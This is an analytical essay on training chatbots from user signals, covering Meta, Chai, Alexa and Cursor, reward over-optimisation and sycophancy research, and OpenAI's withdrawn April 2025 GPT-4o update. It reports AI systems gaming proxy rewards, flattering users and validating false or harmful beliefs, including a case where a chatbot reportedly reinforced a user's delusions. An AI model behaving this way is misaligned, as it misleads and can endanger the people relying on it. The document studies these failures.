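Meta's check on the reward model could not have revealed this, because it tested only whether the model's scores predicted hearts, and users could give more hearts to a less helpful chatbot. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts. The later versions that it scored higher also got more hearts.

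The reward model was also poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, which people seldom reward with a heart. The researchers tried filtering the worst examples out of its training data, saw little improvement, and relied on the safety reward to compensate. To reduce the goodbyes, they recommended keeping the weight on hearts low and suggested counting hearts only when the helpfulness score is high. The model trained with a lower weight avoided the repeated farewells and most of the loss of helpfulness, but it still said "bye" nearly three times as often as the baseline.

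### Longer conversations on Chai

Chai, an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters, rewarded almost the opposite behaviour. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained small reward models to predict whether a user would keep writing after a reply, or press the button that asks for a different one. The chatbot wrote four possible replies to each message, and the app sent the one that scored highest. This did not change the chatbot's weights, but users' behaviour still shaped what later users read, and the company planned to later retrain the chatbot itself on new conversations.

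A thirty-day A/B test compared three of these reward models with having none.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations the most also produced the smallest increase in returning users. A company that chose a model by conversation length would therefore have picked the least effective one for keeping its customers. Neither conversation length nor the number of returning users measures whether people were better off. Someone who talks to an AI companion for longer and on more days may be less lonely, or may be seeing less of other people.

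Star ratings were even less useful. Users gave about 84% of rated messages on Chai the top score of four stars, and a reward model trained to predict four-star messages had no detectable effect on conversation length. Low ratings were more informative because they were rare. Reward models trained to predict which messages would avoid one star, or avoid both one and two stars, lengthened conversations by 9 to 10%.

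The paper's results warrant some caution because it reads like an unfinished draft, with the letter X in place of several numbers, and the chatbot was GPT-J, a small model that was already old in 2023. But one side experiment is relevant to faster products like Composer. Adding a one-second delay made conversations 3% shorter, so users' behaviour can depend on a reply's speed as well as its content.

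Both companies offered companionship to at least some of their users. Meta counted when people said goodbye, so its signal favoured replies that ended a conversation, while Chai counted when people wrote again, so its signal favoured replies that kept it going. The difference probably came from the companies' choice of what to count, since the two groups of users are unlikely to have wanted such different things.

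### Alexa's rephrased requests

Amazon's voice assistant Alexa learned from a more informative reaction, the user's rephrasing of a failed request. For example, someone asks for "maj and dragons", hears that Alexa can't find it, and says "play imagine dragons". The second request shows both that the first attempt failed and what the person probably meant. In *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents*, Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues (2019) used such sequences to correct later customers' requests before Alexa acted on them.

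Amazon took three months of anonymised requests from millions of Alexa customers and grouped consecutive requests made within 45 seconds of each other. A group counted as a failure if the customer cut Alexa off or gave up after an error message, and otherwise as a success. For each request, the system estimated how likely customers were to move on to another request, and how often that other request succeeded. If the product of the two was higher than the first request's success rate, the other request became a candidate to replace it. Alexa looked up the best replacement in a table that Amazon rebuilt every day, so engineers could remove a bad entry without retraining anything.

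In an A/B test, these rewrites cut failed requests by more than 30%. Among rewrites that made a significant difference, nearly twelve helped for every one that hurt. One mistaken rewrite changed a request for "carter five" by the rapper Lil Wayne to "carter four", possibly because the first had been failing for a while and people had settled for something similar. To catch such errors, Amazon compared Alexa's results with and without each rewrite, and blocked the rewrites that made them worse.

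This is close to the ideal case for Cursor's argument about unforgiving users, because people know which song they wanted, hear the wrong one within seconds and have no reason to be polite about it. But continual retraining caused a problem that had nothing to do with users' judgement. Ponnusamy, Mathialagan and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI*. Alexa often misheard requests for the song "Team" by Lorde as "play theme". After the system learned to correct this, customers got their song and stopped complaining. However, the training data recorded these successes under the original words, "play theme", so the system treated them as a request that needed no correction and stopped correcting it. Complaints returned, the system relearned the correction, and the cycle repeated.

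Always recording the rewrite as a step in the conversation caused the reverse error. If Alexa wrongly changed a good request and the customer objected, the good request looked like the faulty one. To fix this, the researchers compared how often a request succeeded with and without its rewrite, and gave the rewrite more weight in the data when it helped. The old system had become less accurate over time despite learning from new feedback, while the new one improved. In about six weeks of A/B tests, the new system reduced failures by a further 23 to 31%, depending on the language. However, if a popular rewrite suddenly went wrong, removing it could take about as many complaints as it had past successes.

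### Feedback that arrives hours later

Cursor continued to use records of its customers' work after SpaceX bought it. The $60 billion purchase was completed in August 2026, according to The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*, and the product became Grok Build on 30 November, according to Bonifacic (2026) in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*. Grok 4.5 came out between those dates. SpaceX and Cursor trained it together on material that included trillions of tokens of Cursor data, much of it showing how developers and agents work with code. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* does not mention updates every few hours like those Composer received, so it is unclear whether the live cycle continued.

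Cursor admits in the announcement that an earlier copy of its own codebase accidentally ended up in the training data. This gave the model an advantage on CursorBench, which the company had used to screen new versions of Composer. A test drawn from real work is realistic, but its answers become harder to keep out of the training data as more real work is used for training.

Longer tasks create a different difficulty, because user feedback is scarcer and arrives later. When Jackson and colleagues described Composer's live training, most sessions were short and feedback arrived within an hour of an edit. More recently, according to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7*, that model's reinforcement learning concentrated on problems that take many hours. A user who leaves an agent to work that long may react only once, at the end. The engineers expected such feedback to be clearer, because the user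 is judging a finished result. But if a job takes eight hours and Cursor releases a new model every five hours, the feedback applies to a version that is already out of date.

A single verdict also gives little information about which of several hundred steps deserved credit or blame. Cursor gives the example of an agent that calls a nonexistent tool, receives an error message and carries on successfully. The mistake hardly affects the final reward, so training does little to correct it. For Composer 2.5, Cursor added feedback at the point of the error. Engineers insert a short hint there, such as a list of the available tools, and measure how it changes the probabilities the model assigns to its next words. They then train the model to produce probabilities closer to those without the hint being present.

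This requires a person or program to find the bad step first. While a call to a missing tool leaves an error message in the log, a wrong assumption made in the first hour may not show up there, and the user may discover it only weeks after approving the result.

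## Why maximising approval changes what a model says

Training treats users' verdicts the same way whether they arrive within seconds or after eight hours. A little mathematics shows how much more likely training makes a well-rated response, and why it can also spread habits nobody asked for.

### How a reward changes the odds

Developers usually penalise a model for moving too far from where it started, because the starting model writes sensible text and the reward covers only some of what makes text sensible. Training then looks for the policy with the highest value of

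$$\text{average reward} - b \times \text{KL divergence from the starting model}$$

The KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Here it is the logarithm of a response's new probability divided by its old one, averaged over the new model's responses. It is zero if nothing has changed. The number *b* sets the penalty for each unit of divergence, so a large *b* keeps the new model close to the old one.

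This problem has an exact solution, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) take as their starting point in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback):

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/b}}{Z(x)}$$

Here *y* is one possible response to the prompt *x*, and *r*(*x*, *y*) is its reward. The starting model gives *y* with probability π<sub>old</sub>, and the trained model with probability π<sub>new</sub>. The constant *e* is about 2.718, and *Z*(*x*) is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. If one response scores *b* more than another, training multiplies its probability relative to the other by about 2.7. Real training only approximates this.

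The reward applies to whole responses, so anything that tends to appear in well-rewarded responses spreads with them. For a trait that a response either has or lacks, such as flattery, the change in how often it appears is to first order

$$\frac{1}{b}\,\mathrm{Cov}(g, r) = \frac{p\,(1-p)\,(\bar r_1 - \bar r_0)}{b}$$

where *g* is 1 for a response with the trait and 0 for one without, and *p* is the share of the starting model's responses that have it. The average reward is $\bar r_1$ with the trait and $\bar r_0$ without. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when responses with the trait tend to score higher. The trait need not be the reason for the higher score, as the needless goodbyes of Meta's chatbot showed.

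The factor *p*(1 − *p*) also matters. It is zero if the starting model never shows the trait and close to zero if it rarely does, so a reward has little effect when the model already gives a fact such high probability that the user's beliefs don't affect its answer.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A model flatters in 30% of its responses and is candid in the other 70%. A reward for accuracy gives 1.0 to a candid response and 0.4 to a flattering one. Users prefer flattery, so a reward for approval gives 0.5 to a candid response and 0.9 to a flattering one. The developer sets *b* to 0.2 and takes a weighted average of the two rewards.

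| Weight on approval | Reward for candour | Reward for flattery | Flattery after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.40 | 2% |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.65 | 21% |
| 70% | 0.65 | 0.75 | 41% |

With equal weights, the odds of flattery start at 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. Flattery scores 0.1 less than candour, so training multiplies those odds by *e*<sup>−0.1/0.2</sup>, or 0.61. The new odds are 0.26, a probability of 21%.

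With equal weights, the combined reward still favours candour, and training still makes the model less flattering than it was at the start. But suppose the developer's previous release was trained on accuracy alone, and its users met flattery 2% of the time. After the update they meet it 20% of the time, an increase the developer will miss by checking only whether the combined reward favours candour. Adding the approval reward has done harm by diluting the accuracy reward, and OpenAI believes this kind of dilution happened in the ChatGPT update it withdrew in April 2025. Keeping the accuracy reward at full strength and adding an equally strong approval reward would still raise flattery to 14%.

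The first-order formula predicts 19.5% and 40.5% for the last two rows, which is close. For accuracy alone it predicts a negative percentage, because the gap between the rewards is three times *b*, too large for the approximation to hold. Shapira and colleagues show that when training is this strong, rare responses with extremely high rewards can decide the outcome. Flattery could then spread even if flattering responses scored worse on average.

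### Over-optimisation

The example also leaves out the errors of a reward model, which hard optimisation exploits. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. To avoid paying for many human judgements, they used one large reward model, the "gold" model, in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model, then optimised language models against the proxies and checked the results with the gold model.

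The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. When the researchers simply picked the highest-scoring of several candidate answers, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence. The constant α describes how fast real quality improves at first, and β how fast the proxy's errors eat into the gain. Quality peaks at *d* = α/2β, and by *d* = α/β the whole improvement has gone. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve, with log *d* in place of *d* inside the bracket. Larger proxies and more data delayed the decline. A higher penalty on divergence did not improve the curve, and merely stopped the model earlier along it, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings. In their experiments, then, *b* worked as a brake and did nothing to correct the reward.

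Optimising an inaccurate reward makes answers worse when its errors favour particular behaviour, as when a reward model overrates confident prose. If the errors were random noise unrelated to quality, harder optimisation would improve answers less than the scores indicated but would not make them worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simpler case of harmless error, a proxy reward that overrates every answer by the same amount and so still ranks them correctly.

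Quality can also fall without rising first. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model whose proxy reward improved between the 15th and 45th of 476 training steps, while its accuracy on held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, its answers to 141 of 320 test questions had changed from right to wrong, and only four had changed from wrong to right. The answers had also become 86 words longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

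*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) also found the same kind of curve in methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Retraining reward models on fresh human feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less than the one before, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

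How much does it help to have more feedback? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the real improvement grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and *K* is the KL divergence the developer allows. The smaller of log *M* and *K* sets the limit, so training harder without more data soon stops paying. Because of the logarithm, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit set by the data by only about 41%. The formula fitted experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model closely. For a company with millions of clicks this is a modest return, and it assumes that the comparisons reflect the thing the company cares about, even if noisily. If users approve of answers that are bad for them, further clicks only measure their approval more precisely.

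### Impulses and considered preferences

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) explain in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* how an online platform can make its users worse off even when it is trying to make them happy and has no interest in profit. They give the example of a party guest who finishes a bowl of potato chips. The host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, but the guest may have been hoping that the host would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, the guest would have welcomed the refill.

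Their model splits a user into an impulsive self and a considered self, and counts only the considered self's preferences as what the user wants. After each post or video, there is a probability *p* that the impulsive self moves straight on to the next. Otherwise the considered self decides whether to stay. After each item there is also a probability *q* that the considered self still has something to gain from another. In the simplest version, the average session length *L* and the benefit *U* to the considered self are

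$$L = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad U = \frac{v}{1-q} - W L$$

where *v* is the value of an item that the considered self wants, and *W* is the value of whatever else the user could have done in the time it takes to consume one item.

For illustration, suppose *v* is 2, *W* is 1, *q* is 0.8 and *p* is 0.5. The user consumes six items on average, five of them worthwhile, and gains 4. If the platform switches to more tempting content and *p* rises to 0.8, sessions lengthen to nine items but the gain drops to 1. At *p* = 0.9, a session would last 14 items and leave the user worse off by 4, so the considered self, foreseeing this, stays away. The company sees engagement climb steadily until people suddenly quit. If it had instead offered content with more lasting value, raising *q* to 0.9 with *p* still at 0.5, sessions would have grown from six items to eleven and the gain from 4 to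 9.

Both changes would pass an A/B test that measures session length, and Chai's results pointed to the same danger. Kleinberg and colleagues wrote about feeds of existing content, but a quick click under a chatbot's answer could also reflect an impulse that the user would later reject. Unlike over-optimisation, this problem remains even if the reward model predicts users' behaviour perfectly. The developer needs other evidence of what people want when they have had time to think.

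### Whether people's preferences cause sycophancy

The usual explanation of sycophancy is that people prefer answers that agree with them, reward models learn this preference, and training amplifies it. Shapira and colleagues worked out when a reward model learns to favour agreement over correction. It learns this only from comparisons between the two, and only if the average log-odds of agreement winning (the logarithm of the ratio of its chance of winning to its chance of losing) is positive. A reward model can therefore favour correction even when raters prefer agreement most of the time. For example, if raters preferred the agreeing answer by 60 to 40 in nine comparisons and rejected it by 99 to 1 in a tenth, the average would be negative.

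They then tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user had suggested or defended a wrong answer. For each question they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. Choosing the best-scoring answer from a larger pool made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest. Maximising these scores can therefore increase sycophancy, but whether it does so overall depends on what people ask.

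Shapira and colleagues also suspect, but did not test, that the bias gets worse when people rate answers to their own prompts, as users normally do, because someone who holds a false belief will tend to prefer the answer that agrees with it.

Human preference data contain some bias towards agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, used a language model to grade how far answers in three collections validated the user. In one collection, crowdworkers preferred the more validating answer 35.5% of the time and the less validating one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a collection designed to capture diverse values. Much of this was harmless, since people often preferred agreement when the user was right. But when users made unsound moral or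 interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Arena and slightly negative in Community Alignment. The bias therefore seems to depend heavily on how a developer collects judgements.

Replacing people with an AI judge does not necessarily remove the bias. The Meta researchers had a model write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness. The instructions for "social harmony" rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." A small model trained on such instructions agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for instructions that favoured the opposite values. The researchers picked the 20 values because they were likely to cause trouble, so even this small difference is probably larger than typical.

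### Sycophancy before preference training

Maximising approval may not be the main cause of sycophancy, since a model can acquire most of it before it starts to learn from preferences. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. On three tests of sycophancy, the models already had at least 92% of their later score before the preference stage began. That stage raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

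Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion about one of the same models, OLMo 3 7B, in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. The table gives the model's sycophancy scores as percentages.

| Test of OLMo 3 7B | After pre-training | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer after rebuttals (Yang and colleagues) | 78 | 61 | 64 |
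| Shares the user's stated opinion (Yang and colleagues) | 72 | 80 | 82 |
| Validates the user or avoids direct advice (Yang and colleagues) | 53 | 84 | 88 |
| Drops a correct multiple-choice answer when challenged (Blank and colleagues) | Not measured | 12 | 32 |

The first and last rows describe similar behaviour, but the preference stage adds 3 points in one and 20 in the other. Yang and colleagues used rebuttals that escalated to citing sources, while Blank and colleagues averaged results over challenges that ranged from "Are you sure?" to angry demands. The tougher rebuttals had already overturned most correct answers before preference training, which may have left less room for an increase.

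Most of the jump in sycophancy that Blank and colleagues found came from training pairs in which a large model, Qwen3-32B, had written every preferred answer and a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, had written every rejected answer. Human approval therefore cannot directly explain the jump. On their test, the large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the tiny one. Training on these pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, and swapping the preferred and rejected answers lowered it to 0.6%.

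The pairs showed no obvious bias towards agreement. A language model acting as judge found agreement with the user in about 6% of both preferred and rejected answers. When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, it was the preferred one only 10.6% of the time. Deleting the 60,000 most suspicious pairs did not help. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) also found almost no sign of sycophancy in the same data. Blank and colleagues conclude that OLMo 3 did not learn a general preference for agreement of the kind Shapira and colleagues describe. Their result does not settle whether models learn one from human ratings, but it means that a developer cannot rule out sycophancy by reading the training data.

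### Deferring and caving in

Part of the disagreement arises because researchers use "sycophancy" for different behaviours. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) separated deferring to a claim in the question ("I think the answer is B") from dropping an answer when the user objects to it. The study compared 13 versions of models from five families. Every pre-trained model already deferred, and gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who was usually wrong. Dropping an answer in response to "Are you sure? I don't think that's right" was largely absent from the pre-trained models that could be tested, but present in every later version, including those that had received only supervised fine-tuning.

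Counting how often a model changes its answer can understate how much users influence it. A model changes its answer only if the user's claim shifts its probabilities enough to overcome its original answer's lead. In the models studied, training after pre-training made that lead two to twenty times larger. A finished model may therefore change its answer less often than it did before that training, even if the user's claim shifts its probabilities just as much.

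Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied 741 model versions from 30 lines of development and found both deferring and caving in before post-training in most of them. They wrote the model's first verdict themselves, which may explain why they saw more early caving in, since a model may more easily give up a verdict it did not produce. In OLMo 3 7B, yielding rose sharply when its developers added examples of instructions and answers late in pre-training. Later training modestly raised or lowered the average amount of yielding, but largely determined which questions a model would yield on.

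Even sycophancy that appears before preference training may come partly from human approval. Yang and colleagues point out that other companies' chatbots, already trained on preferences, wrote much of the material used for supervised fine-tuning. None of these studies trained a model on ratings from its own users, and most of the models were far smaller than those people use every day. The studies give good reason to doubt that approval is the only source of sycophancy, but no reason to think that adding an approval reward to a finished assistant is safe.

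The measurements are also weaker than the precise percentages suggest. A model may change its answer to please the user or just because its answers are unstable. Partway through its training, OLMo 3 7B abandoned its assigned verdict 46% of the time after a remark that expressed no disagreement. Huang and Cai subtracted such changes, but many tests do not. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, reviewed five common ways of measuring sycophancy and found that none measured whether people perceived the answers as sycophantic. *PARROT* (2025) reports correlations below 0.3 between the parts of one existing benchmark, so a model that does badly on one part may do well on another. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites evidence that phrasing the user's view as a question instead of an assertion changes the result substantially. Rehani, Oldemburgo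 de Mello and colleagues (2026) have since published a psychometrically validated measure, *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, but the studies that traced sycophancy through training used other tests.

Sycophancy also depends partly on what the assistant knows about the user. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a short profile of the user directly before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models, without any change to the models' weights. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The users and profiles were synthetic, so the size of the effect in everyday use is uncertain.

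## The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025

In April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, OpenAI released a version trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days and published two explanations. This is the best-documented failure of its kind in a commercial product, although most of the evidence comes from OpenAI and its staff.

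### From release to rollback

The update changed GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI began releasing it on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday, when chief executive Sam Altman announced that it had improved the model's intelligence and personality. Users started complaining almost at once. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, by New York Times reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), describes someone mockingly asking whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". *OpenAI Says It's Identified Why ChatGPT Became a Groveling Sycophant*, by Tangermann, describes a user who chose to save a toaster rather than three cows and two cats from a runaway trolley. ChatGPT said this was not wrong, "it's just revealing."

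Those replies were mostly embarrassing. OpenAI was more concerned that the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions.

OpenAI monitored the update over the weekend and decided on Sunday to withdraw it. Late that night, engineers changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. This was quick because it did not change the model's weights, but such instructions affect a model's behaviour less than further training does. On Monday 28 April, OpenAI began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

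In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer explanation on 2 May covered the training and the tests before release.

Withdrawing the update removed the most obvious flattery, but the version that OpenAI restored was also too agreeable. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, staff called the withdrawn version HH and its replacement GG. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote around the time of the withdrawal that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG, which dated from late March, was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because an older version would have been worse at maths, science and coding.

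### Changes in training

Updates to ChatGPT usually combine many small changes that engineers have tested separately. HH, the update that OpenAI withdrew, included better use of user feedback, improvements to memory and fresher data. OpenAI also added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company had reason to expect this to help, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

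Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The approval reward similarly diluted the accuracy reward in the previous section's example. OpenAI did not disclose what the primary reward measured or how much weight it gave the ratings.

OpenAI called this an "early assessment" and wrote that each change "may have played a part". The ratings are therefore a likely contributor, but nobody has shown that they were the only cause. OpenAI could have separated the effects of the changes by retraining the model several times, leaving out a different change each time, but neither of its explanations mentions such an experiment. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report more definitely that staff traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked. Their account also comes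 from people at OpenAI, so it does not independently confirm the company's.

It is also unclear how new the use of ratings was. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, was surprised that OpenAI had collected ratings for years but apparently not used them in this way before. But OpenAI's explanation of 29 April describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a normal part of how it shapes its models. The "additional" reward may have been a new use of data that already influenced training in another way. If GG was trained without ratings, something else must have made it too agreeable.

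### How the update passed its checks

Before a release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts. These covered maths, coding, personality and general usefulness, and HH mostly did well. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour discouraged it and Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. Researchers at OpenAI were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but had not yet turned this work into release tests.

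Safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly tested for harm that a malicious user might cause. OpenAI also tested answers to high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health. Praise for a bad business plan would pass both kinds of test. The company had some tests for false statements and deception, but used them mainly to track progress over time and not to block a launch.

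Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that HH felt slightly off. These testers are experienced staff who talk to the model at length and judge whether it behaves as intended, a process OpenAI calls "vibe checks." The company says sycophancy was not explicitly on their list of things to look for, and some testers were more worried about changes in tone and style.

Employees gave Hill and Valentino-DeVries a more critical account. They said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and too lavish with praise, and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if that discussion took place outside the formal testing. But they give different impressions of how much the company knew, and by the employees' account at least one team had correctly identified the fault before release.

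Finally, OpenAI ran A/B tests on a small share of its users, comparing a handful of versions that had scored well on intelligence and safety. Users clearly preferred HH's answers and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back each day. These results conflicted with the testers' impressions, but OpenAI released HH because users had liked it. OpenAI later called this decision "the wrong call".

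### Why an A/B test of approval missed the flattery

The A/B test could not correct the ratings because it relied on the same kind of judgement. A model that had become more flattering by training on ratings would earn higher ratings in the test. In the previous section's invented example, raising the share of flattering responses from 2% to 21% increases average approval from 0.51 to 0.58 and lowers average accuracy from 0.99 to 0.87. A company that tracked only approval would miss the loss of accuracy. OpenAI also used the test to choose among several versions, and picking the best-liked one would tend to favour flattery a second time, after training.

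Flattery can increase daily return visits as well as the ratings people click under an answer. Return visits appeared to be separate evidence because they record what people do, but two measures that share a bias will agree, which can make a bad result look well supported. The same problem affects one of OpenAI's first proposed remedies, giving more weight to long-term satisfaction. This would help if people tired of flattery or came to regret the advice, but much less if the company judged satisfaction by how often they returned.

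There are two possible reasons why users complained so loudly about a version that others had liked in testing. The people who complained in public may not have been typical users. Also, users in the A/B test saw HH mainly in their own conversations, where praise for their ideas could seem deserved, while people on social media saw it praise the soggy cereal cafe. OpenAI has not published the test results, so it is hard to know how much each reason explains.

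To catch HH, OpenAI needed a measure that would get worse as flattery increased. For example, it could have given the model plans that experts considered bad and counted how many it endorsed. This test may miss other forms of sycophancy, but the model would not score better for pleasing users with praise.

### OpenAI's promises and its later models

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat personality problems, unreliability and deception as possible reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process and give expert testers' judgements more weight. It planned to let volunteers try some versions early, and to announce even small updates and list their known limitations.

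The clearest evidence that OpenAI acted on these promises is in its *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025), a report on the safety tests of its next main model. On a test using conversations similar to real ones, the latest version of GPT-4o had a sycophancy score of 0.145 (lower is better), while GPT-5's standard version scored 0.052 and its slower reasoning version 0.040. This time OpenAI also measured sycophancy directly in real use. In early A/B tests of the standard version, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

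The offline scores are less convincing because OpenAI also used its sycophancy score as a reward in training. GPT-5 was therefore trained on something close to the test, and could have learned to avoid the flattery that the grader detected while keeping subtler kinds. The results from real conversations make it unlikely that this accounts for the whole improvement, although OpenAI does not explain in the card how it identified sycophantic replies in those conversations. GPT-5 also continued to learn from its users, because the software that chose which version of the model answered a question was trained on signals including which responses people preferred and when they switched models.

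Some users found GPT-5 cold. OpenAI soon made it "warmer and friendlier", with small touches such as "Good question", and reported that internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy. A model can be warm without flattering users, but praising every question is close to flattery. In *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one person complained that "Great question!" was now appearing where it had not before.

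By October 2025, OpenAI was also under commercial pressure. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users. He declared a "Code Orange" and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year. The company was still working towards the kind of measure that had favoured HH, although this does not show that it knowingly made ChatGPT more sycophantic again.

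That month, OpenAI also updated the default model with help from more than 170 mental health experts. It reported that replies falling short of its standards in sensitive conversations had become 65–80% less common. Later safety reports cover such conversations, but neither OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) nor its report on ChatGPT's August 2026 models, *GPT-5.6* (2026), has a safety test heading for sycophancy. OpenAI may still test for it internally, but readers of these reports cannot tell whether the improvement in GPT-5 has lasted.

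The August report also describes a new disagreement between offline and online tests. In deliberately difficult simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of acceptable replies fell from 96.7% for the previous default model to 90.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the new models. Tests with real users showed no increase in undesirable replies, and OpenAI released the model and promised to investigate the difference. This decision had better support than the one in April 2025 because the online tests measured undesirable replies rather than approval. But dangerous conversations about self-harm are a small part of ordinary use, so a test with real users could easily miss a change that the simulations were built to detect.

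### Protests over the loss of GPT-4o

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default in August 2025. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and according to VentureBeat they valued the older model's conversational tone, emotional responsiveness and consistency. OpenAI soon restored it for paying subscribers. In January, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It explained that some of these users had wanted more time to move their work and preferred the model's style and warmth.

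By then, only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on a given day. This figure probably understates how many people wanted to use it, because free users could not select it. Even 0.1% is a lot of people for a service that had 800 million weekly users in late 2025.

The reaction in February was intense. In its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), the #keep4o movement accused OpenAI of breaking promises about how long the model would last and called its retirement a "calculated breach of trust". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users had begun building their own substitutes. After the switch-off, TechRadar's *'I'm grieving'* (2026) quoted people who mourned "erased" AI friends. These people had come to depend on a particular model that OpenAI could remove whenever it chose.

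OpenAI writes that feedback from users who wanted GPT-4o back "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which offered more personality and let people adjust the assistant's warmth and enthusiasm. Letting people choose a friendlier style is reasonable and avoids imposing it on everyone. But people who disliked GPT-4o's manner had little reason to campaign, so a company that listened mainly to the protesters could bring back some of the behaviour it had tried to remove.

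### Lawsuits over GPT-4o

OpenAI has admitted that the April update was sycophantic and that it released the update despite testers' doubts. It has not accepted the much broader claims made in lawsuits over deaths and mental illness. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases in which people had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalised, and three died. The cases are serious enough to investigate, but the count cannot show how often ChatGPT caused a crisis, because people who are already unwell may use it more.

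HH was live for less than a week, so it can explain little of what happened over the following months. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself on 5 August 2025, more than three months after the rollback. According to the complaints described by the Daily Journal, he had spent hundreds of hours talking to GPT-4o, and it had reinforced his belief that family and friends were spying on him and trying to kill him. His estate sued in federal court that December, alleging that ChatGPT's design contributed to his suicide. In April 2026, a judge refused to pause the case while a state court considered his mother's death, because the state case might not settle what caused Soelberg's death. The judge did not rule on whether the allegations were true.

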